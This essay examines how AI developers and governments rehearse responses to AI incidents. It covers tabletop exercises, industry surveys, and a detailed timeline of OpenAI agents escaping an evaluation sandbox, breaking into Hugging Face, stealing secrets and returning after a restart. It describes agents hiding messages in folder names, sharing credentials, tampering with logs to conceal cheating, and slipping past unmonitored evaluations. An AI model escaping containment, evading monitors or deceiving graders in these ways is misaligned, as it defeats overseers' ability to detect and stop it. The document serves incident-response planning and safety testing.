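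The participants' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could have serious consequences. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

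The runs do not show how long it would take to identify the attacker. Participants asked for a way to do this quickly, but nobody examined any code or network records, and the organisers told them who the attacker was at the start of the second half. The scenario writers chose to have a week pass in the story. A real investigation might take a day or several months, and the officials would have to act in the meantime.

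In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own most of the machines and might have imported some, so the government would need help from firms at home and abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker might disable a software switch. Ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

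Repeating the scenario with different people was worthwhile. Nearly everything the groups proposed required officials to talk to companies and other governments, but participants in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks. An organiser who held only one run would probably have missed that problem. Together, the four runs took about 100 hours of participants' time, less than the largest of the health-department tabletops described earlier.

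The groups differed in how close they were to the people who would make these decisions. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials. Smith and colleagues do not break down their findings by group, so a reader can't tell whether the officials reasoned differently from the analysts. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

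RAND's aim was to collect ideas about what the government would need in such a crisis, so these weaknesses matter less than they would in a test of readiness. A mixed group may even be an advantage for collecting ideas. RAND plans to give some later groups the abilities that the first four lacked, such as fast attribution, or to have them criticise a finished playbook. Comparing the groups given those abilities with the first four could show which missing ability changes people's decisions most.

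### RAND's European sessions

RAND Europe ran its sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Officials played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Halfway through, a competing model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

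The second half removed the easiest solution. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to restrict the model, but once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back. Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated all three sessions, though they list seven:

- when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine problem;
- how to act against a national AI company that the government has supported;
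- how to manage the risk when nobody can reliably assess what the model can do;
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models;
- how to protect critical infrastructure;
- how to use the crisis to bring about lasting improvements;
- whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

In the discussion of thresholds, participants had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Governments could prevent this by setting a trigger in advance, for example that an AI-enabled attack has put three hospitals out of action for a day. Officials could then debate whether three is the right number without delaying a response.

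Officials also found that they depended on the developer for information about the risk, because they had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and the developer could choose what to share. RAND's summary suggests that governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. Because all the participants played cabinet members, the sessions could not show what a real developer would know in the first hours or how willingly it would share it. CISA did include AI developers in 2024, but it used a different scenario.

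### Exercises inside AI companies

Much less is public about the exercises AI companies hold for themselves. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic event (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The event they had in mind was most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

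The planning was mainly political. Executives expected a public revolt against AI and a rush to regulate it, and they wanted to influence the resulting laws. According to the article, they considered worst cases but concentrated on educating members of Congress.

OpenAI told Axios that it holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios. These exercises may be separate from the executives' political planning. The wording suggests discussion rather than simulation, and OpenAI didn't say whether any scenario involves stopping a model. Anthropic declined to comment, but it may still hold exercises.

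NDTV and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* covered the same story, but both relied on Axios, so the three articles count as one source. Axios described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from customers of South Korean financial firms, but Digital Trends wrongly reported that "rogue AI agents" had hit two banks. The difference between a human attacker using AI and a rogue AI would have changed the whole response in RAND's American exercise.

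Preparing for the public's reaction to an AI incident is different from preparing to contain a model. In a political rehearsal, the harm is already public, and executives, lawyers and press officers decide what to tell senators and how to answer calls for a pause in AI development. Discussion suits this well because the real response would also be mostly talking and writing.

A containment exercise begins with an alert that may be false. Engineers have to decide whether to believe it, then cut off the model's access and check that the model has stopped. The developer in the invented Saturday-night example could rehearse its testimony to Congress for weeks without learning that its on-call engineer wasn't allowed to stop a test. Companies have good reason to rehearse containment too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed its models' break-in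 at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What companies told the AI Safety Index

Some developers have given a little more detail in answer to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for AI companies about twice a year. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, it graded nine companies, and five of them returned its survey. One question asked which of these measures they had in place:

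- a way to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year;
- a way to restrict what a model can do, also tested in the past year;
- at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past year;
- a written plan with a trigger for using it, a named commander and a duty roster that covers day and night;
- a 24-hour protocol and contacts for reaching government agencies.

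Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic chose only "other". OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words, and Anthropic referred readers to its published safety documents. The Index shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta.

A tick is weak evidence because it gives no times and doesn't show whether staff knew the test was coming. Z.ai got a D-minus overall and had no published safety framework, though the Index credits it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers don't rule out that they had held drills, since a company that chose to explain itself may have left them out.

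OpenAI's answer includes one action that its staff carried out. In 2025, they withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Because they did this on a live service, it is better evidence that OpenAI can replace a faulty model than a discussion would be. It is much weaker evidence that the company could contain an escaped model, because restoring an earlier version changes the model that customers use but does not affect a copy running on someone else's computer.

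OpenAI also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff when an agent may be acting against a user's intentions or breaking company rules. The system addresses detection, which the government exercises left to the facilitator. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often the system misses such behavior or how quickly staff respond to an alert.

The survey also asked a question relevant to the European officials' complaint about information: whether companies had a written policy to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI answered that it had no such policy, and Google DeepMind answered that it aims to share relevant information with governments in some cases. Laws such as California's require developers to report certain incidents, but governments might still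 have to rely on companies to volunteer dangerous test results.

### Companies that use AI

AI incident exercises are rare outside the firms that train the models. Only 8% of organisations regularly run them, according to a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT security and auditing. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports that 64% of respondents' organisations had never run one, while 17% included AI in broader cyber exercises and 16% planned to start. The four figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people gave more than one answer.

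ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* gives results for Europe, and The New Indian Express's *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* gives results for India.

| Sample | Respondents | Run AI exercises regularly | Have run none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Over 1,800 | 8% | 64% |
| Europe | 494 | 5% | 71% |
| India | 147 | 21% | 49% |

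The Indian sample is small, so even if ISACA had chosen respondents at random, the 21% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. In Europe, only 3% had mature, formal instructions for AI incidents.

These figures are weak evidence about AI developers, because most of the organisations presumably use AI rather than train it. The scenarios Hinton lists are also different: leaks of sensitive data through AI systems, AI-assisted fraud and phishing, and misuse of AI by employees. In all three, the danger comes from people or poor data handling rather than from a model acting on its own. An "exercise" could be anything from a short meeting to a full simulation.

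Insurers may unintentionally make the gap harder to see. They ask applicants for cyber insurance how often they hold tabletop exercises, but the questions were written with conventional attacks in mind. Hinton points out that a company can truthfully say it has tested its response plan without considering an AI incident.

In a separate poll, ISACA (2026) also asked more than 3,400 people who work in security, auditing, privacy and related fields about shutdowns. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly. More than half (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some of them may work in departments that would not be told, but many organisations have probably never tried to halt one.

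### Which steps people have rehearsed

In the government exercises, senior people were told what was happening and then decided what to do. The table shows what these exercises and company accounts cover at each stage of a response to a model incident.

| Step | What people discussed | What a company reports having done |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is misbehaving | Little, because facilitators announced the problem | OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents |
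| Find out who or what is responsible | All four American groups asked for faster attribution | Nothing |
| Decide how serious it is | European officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance | OpenAI has escalation thresholds |
| Tell the government and other companies | Both CISA exercises dealt with sharing information | Z.ai has a 24-hour protocol |
| Stop or restrict the model | All four American groups wanted targeted shutdowns | OpenAI withdrew a faulty update; Z.ai tested withdrawal and restrictions |
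| Confirm that it has stopped and find any copies | American participants wanted to track infected systems | Nothing |

Shutdown is the step people most want to rely on, but it has been demonstrated least often. The American groups all asked for it, and Axios reported that a legal requirement for a "kill switch" in advanced AI had support from both US parties and some of the industry. But no official in RAND's exercises had to find out which company to phone, and no engineer had to switch anything off. The evidence that anyone could do it is that OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update and Z.ai ticked boxes on a form. Neither shows that a company can stop an AI agent that has obtained passwords and is working on several machines at once.

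The people who would respond in the first hours are also largely missing from these accounts. Cabinet members would probably hear about an escaped model only after an engineer had noticed it, and by then the best time to stop it might have passed. A developer may also need help from the companies it rents computers from. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft both attended CISA's first exercise, but CISA's account doesn't mention a shutdown.

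Companies may be running better exercises in private, since a detailed report on a failed containment drill would help an attacker. But a developer could publish some results at little risk, such as how many unannounced shutdown drills it held in a year, how many succeeded, and how long the slowest one took.

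## Can a discussion test a developer's response to a model incident

When an AI model seriously misbehaves, its developer must do eight things. Staff have to notice the behaviour, judge how dangerous it is, find someone who is allowed to stop the run (a single training or testing job), and stop the model everywhere it is running. They must then find out what it reached, warn the people affected, report to the authorities, and decide when to resume.

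| Task | What a discussion can establish | How to test the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Which monitor should raise an alert, and who receives it | Replay past records; plant a harmless signal |
| Judge | What evidence staff would want, and where they would draw the line | Mix real alerts with false ones, against the clock |
| Find who may stop the run | Whether everyone names the same person, and whether the plan agrees | Call that person at night without warning |
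| Stop it everywhere | The order of steps, and what else would stop working | Time the shutdown of a harmless job with several copies |
| Trace what it reached | Which logs staff would need, and who holds them | Have staff search real logs for a planted trail |
| Warn those affected | Whom to tell, how soon and how much | Ring another company's security team at a weekend |
| Report | Which laws apply, and who signs | Draft a report from incomplete records before the legal deadline |
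| Resume | What the company must know first, and who can refuse | Check that the model can no longer get out |

A discussion comes closest to the real work of judging, reporting and resuming, because these tasks consist largely of talking and writing. It tests very little about stopping, where the difficulty is making the command reach every copy. For noticing, staff can find out in a meeting that a monitor doesn't cover some kinds of run, but not whether it works on the runs it does cover. A failure at any of the first four tasks leaves the model running, so the overall chance of failure rises with each task, as in the six-step calculation earlier.

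### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. In August, OpenAI published a technical report whose detailed chronology shows how long several of the eight tasks took staff.

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools, kept trying to solve these. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to look for them.

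| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet and leave one another messages. An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the package service, and take it offline |
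| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents are back on the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's network |
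| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find the connection |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it when the two companies exchanged information. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. The alert two days later came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

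Responders made the connection by finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asking Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. In a discussion, staff could have decided whom to call at Hugging Face, but they would have had no reason to call without those files.

The alerts that the report dates to 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. The last was at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems. A weekday discussion would have given little idea of that delay. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder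 within minutes on any day of the week.

The decision of 27 June is harder to explain by the time of day or by missing information. Responders knew that agents in the test were using the package service as a message board and to move around the network, yet on-call staff advised against stopping. Judging an alert is a task that suits discussion, and a group could have agreed beforehand that unapproved communication between agents is enough to stop a run. OpenAI is now writing triggers of this kind. But people in an exercise about an escaping model would probably have chosen to stop, regardless of what they might do on an ordinary Saturday.

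The restart on 7 July also went badly. Responders had closed the route they knew about, but the leaders in charge had not understood how important the message board was, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. In the fourth inject of the Saturday-night example, participants are asked what the company needs to know before it restarts.

### Speed, copies, logs and cost

Agents act much faster than the people responding to them. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute on average. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. If responders take half an hour to decide, agents working at the average pace take another 80 or so actions.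 In most discussions, the model does nothing while people talk. A facilitator can correct this by announcing every five minutes what the model has done, whether or not the group has finished.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The agents shared passwords and techniques, so stopping one would not have removed the information it had already shared. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

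In a discussion, shutting a model down sounds like one action, but it can be hard to know where the model is running. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and found another version still running on 29 July. The ten days from 19 to 29 July don't measure how long the danger lasted, because most of those copies were probably not attacking anyone.

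Another difficulty is that a model may tamper with the records developers use to investigate an incident. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the programs that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors rely on, though a more capable model might succeed. It also saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. Participants in a discussion can normally trust the information they are given, so organisers who want to rehearse this problem should give them two conflicting logs and let them work out which to believe.

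Stopping also delays development. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. These decisions are evidence that executives will accept major setbacks when they have time to think, but weaker evidence of what an engineer will do when deciding alone whether to interrupt a colleague's run.

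OpenAI recognised early that business pressures could affect its response to an incident. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's promise of "regular safety drills to stress-test against the pressures of our business". The exercises that OpenAI described to Axios seem to be discussions, and they may not test those pressures, because participants can say "stop" in a meeting without any consequences for the business.

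### Would a discussion have exposed the monitoring gap?

Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

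A discussion would probably have found this gap, because it resulted from a choice about coverage that somebody at the company must have known about. A facilitator would only have needed to ask, "Which monitor would tell us about this, and does it run on this test?" The same meeting might have brought together the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July without understanding what the board meant. The team could have explained it to them in an afternoon.

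However, most scenario discussions begin with an alert, so they would have skipped the question of monitoring. A security lead could truthfully have said that OpenAI monitored its most advanced models, and perhaps nobody present would have known about the exception. The planners would also have had to imagine the failure of a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents got out through unknown flaws, which discussion was unlikely to reveal.

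Even if the question had come up, staff might have accepted the gap. They could have argued that a sandboxed model needs less monitoring than one with access to company systems, which is roughly how OpenAI had set its priorities.

A discussion that began before any alert, with the evaluation team in the room, would probably have found the gap, but it is much less certain that anyone would have closed it. A planted signal would have been more persuasive. If a harmless program had probed the sandbox for a day during an evaluation and no monitor had reacted, managers would have had to explain a failed test rather than weigh a hypothetical concern against other work.

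### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI has since produced three pieces of practical evidence. They cover different parts of the response.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the July incident | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach | Whether current monitors recognise past behaviour | What people would do with the alert; new kinds of behaviour |
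| September incident | Alert within 15 minutes; a person reviewing it 3 minutes later | Detection and first human attention in a real case | Time to a decision and a confirmed stop; incidents that monitors miss |
| Halt system | At most 35 seconds from order to no further output | How fast an order takes effect | Time before the order; anything the model has already left elsewhere |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the replay, in which OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system. This is far better evidence about detection than a security lead's opinion, because the monitors had to find the behaviour in real records. But OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors at catching that sort of behaviour, which may have made the replay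 easier to pass. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers have never seen.

The starting point of the replay is also unclear. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents regained internet access about 76 hours before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face. The "30 hours" is probably counted from a later breakout, on the night of 9 July. If so, the published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have flagged the earlier access.

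Replays are also limited to the settings someone chooses to recreate. In the week it disclosed the incident, OpenAI reported an earlier test in which it had recreated a small set of internal deployments where a model had misbehaved. New safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. This result was encouraging for deployments, but the break-in had come from evaluations. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's concern about a decline in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra.

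OpenAI believes the alert in the replay "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Thirty hours is long enough to do that, but responders had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed the rule and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This should help, because uncertainty now counts in favour of stopping, but a replay can't test whether people would follow the rule.

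The September incident is stronger evidence because it was real. During training, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and queried a public chatbot. Monitors detected it, and a person was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* links the pause to work on containment. The accounts don't give the time the run stopped. One success also can't establish a detection rate, because the record would not include an incident that every monitor missed.

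How quickly monitoring detects a problem depends partly on when the checks run. On its most advanced training runs, OpenAI has a reviewing model check an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier notes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent on a very long turn could otherwise do a lot before its next check.

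The halt system, called Control Room, gives every research job an identification number. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether that number is still valid. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay arises because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each time. If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked. OpenAI also continually looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

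OpenAI's kill switch deals well with copies because one order can cut off every model working on a job, but it doesn't undo what they have done. In July, agents placed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's systems. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may also keep running, though without further output from the model. OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

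If an alert takes 15 minutes, a person starts on it 3 minutes later, the decision uses the full 30 minutes and the halt takes 35 seconds, the model stops after just under 49 minutes. That would be a great improvement on July. But the total is rough, because it combines figures from one real incident, one rule that staff may or may not follow, and one stated maximum. An unannounced test could replace it with a single measured time.

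### What outside assessors can add

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access to its systems, staff and documents that an employee would have. The evaluators can use this access to check claims made in a discussion, for example when everyone has agreed that the on-call engineer can stop any evaluation.

An assessor could interview five engineers separately and ask each whom they would call. If they give three different names, the agreement in the meeting was probably just politeness. But interviews only reveal what people believe, and all five may be wrong about their own permissions. Documents can show what happened earlier. The record of the 27 June alert, for example, might show who advised against stopping and what they knew, but only if someone wrote it down. The assessor has to ask for a demonstration to find out whether the engineer can stop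 the run tonight.

Charnock and colleagues describe the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

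The first visit was mainly about whether monitors could spot bad behaviour, and the second about why models had behaved badly. Neither provides much evidence about what people do after an alert. This is probably partly because a single expert can attack a monitor without disturbing anyone, whereas testing escalation takes up on-call staff's time and might interrupt a valuable run. Serious alerts may also be too rare for an assessor to see one during a short visit. A developer may also be more willing to publish a software flaw, which it can fix, than to admit that its managers ignored a warning.

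Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine whether staff escalate and review alerts properly, and recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. An assessor already on site could choose the night of a test, tell only one or two managers, and watch what happened. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessments. Anthropic's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement, which would suit this kind of test much better than a six-day visit.

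### When a live test is too dangerous

Discussion can seem like the only responsible choice for the worst scenarios. No developer should let a capable model copy itself onto other people's computers to test whether staff can find the copies, or cut off a hospital's power to practise its response. The July incident strengthens this argument, because it began as a test in a sandbox that OpenAI thought was secure. In a discussion, people can also consider extreme decisions, such as asking cloud companies to shut down entire data centres, and reject bad ideas without hurting anyone.

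Only part of a catastrophic scenario is too dangerous to act out. An escape that ends in disaster may start with the same faint alert as a trivial one, and in both cases an engineer has to wake up and stop the same kind of job. A developer can rehearse the alert and the response with a harmless program. It can also let real models attack a sandbox inside a network that has no internet connection. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their containment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Such tests carry some risk, but without them a developer might first face a serious escape attempt during a real incident.

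A discussion of the worst case also depends on what participants think a model can do. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, agents started leaving each other messages in folder names. A group asked in June how agents might communicate would probably not have thought of that, and might have confidently planned to block the wrong channel. Organisers should record as untested any part of a catastrophic scenario that people have only discussed, even if everyone gave sensible answers.

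### A workable sequence of tests

A developer can start with discussion because it costs little and produces a plan to test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, ranked frameworks and playbooks for incident response third for cost-effectiveness. The sequence below goes from a discussion to a test of the whole response. Its thresholds are suggestions that a developer should adjust to its own models.

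| Step | What happens | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Staff work through an escape that no monitor has flagged. For each kind of run, they name the monitor, who gets its alerts and who may stop the run | Nobody has to guess, and someone checks every answer against the real settings within a week |
| Call-out drill | An on-call engineer gets an alert at a random hour and logs in. Every few months, the engineer also rings an outside partner | The engineer logs in within 10 minutes, and the partner's security team answers within 30 |
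| Shutdown drill | Staff stop a harmless job with several copies, one of which is missing from the official list | A separate log shows the listed copies stopped within 5 minutes, and staff find the missing one within an hour |
| Replay test | Monitors process records of past incidents, including some their designers have not seen, mixed with ordinary runs | Every serious incident triggers an alert at least two hours before the first harm, with no more false alarms than staff can review |
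| Unannounced test | A harmless program imitates an escape during a real evaluation | Staff confirm a full stop within an hour of its first forbidden action, and list everything it touched by the next day |
| Restart decision | Staff treat the imitation escape as real until someone outside the research team approves a restart | That person has seen evidence that other routes out are closed too |

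The one-hour limit is based on the July incident, in which agents took about 76 hours to obtain Hugging Face's secrets after regaining internet access. A limit of an hour would have left a wide margin then, but a faster model would leave less. By the rough total above, OpenAI would meet the limit with only about 11 minutes to spare, which is another reason to measure the actual time.

Outside partners should take part in the call-out drills because incidents can begin on their systems. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet through a misconfigured test environment. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A developer's own monitors might never detect activity like that, so partners need to know whom to call, and the developer needs someone available to answer.

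Two or three people should know about the unannounced test and be able to end it at once, and the program should be unable to damage anything even if staff ignore it. The developer could also attach the program to a valuable run and agree beforehand to lose up to an hour's work, so that staff would lose real work by stopping.

Call-out and shutdown drills are short enough to repeat often, so they can provide statistical evidence sooner than discussions can. Ruling out a 10% failure rate requires 29 results without a failure. Twice-yearly discussions would take more than fourteen years to produce that many, while weekly call-out drills would take under seven months, provided they were held on different shifts and at unpredictable times.

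At the restart step, the person in charge should ask for new attempts by capable models to get out by any route they can find, on a network physically cut off from the internet, before giving approval. Checking that the old escape route no longer works is not enough. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt its package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Someone deciding whether to resume could reasonably have taken that as proof that the repair had worked, but agents found another way out less than two days later.
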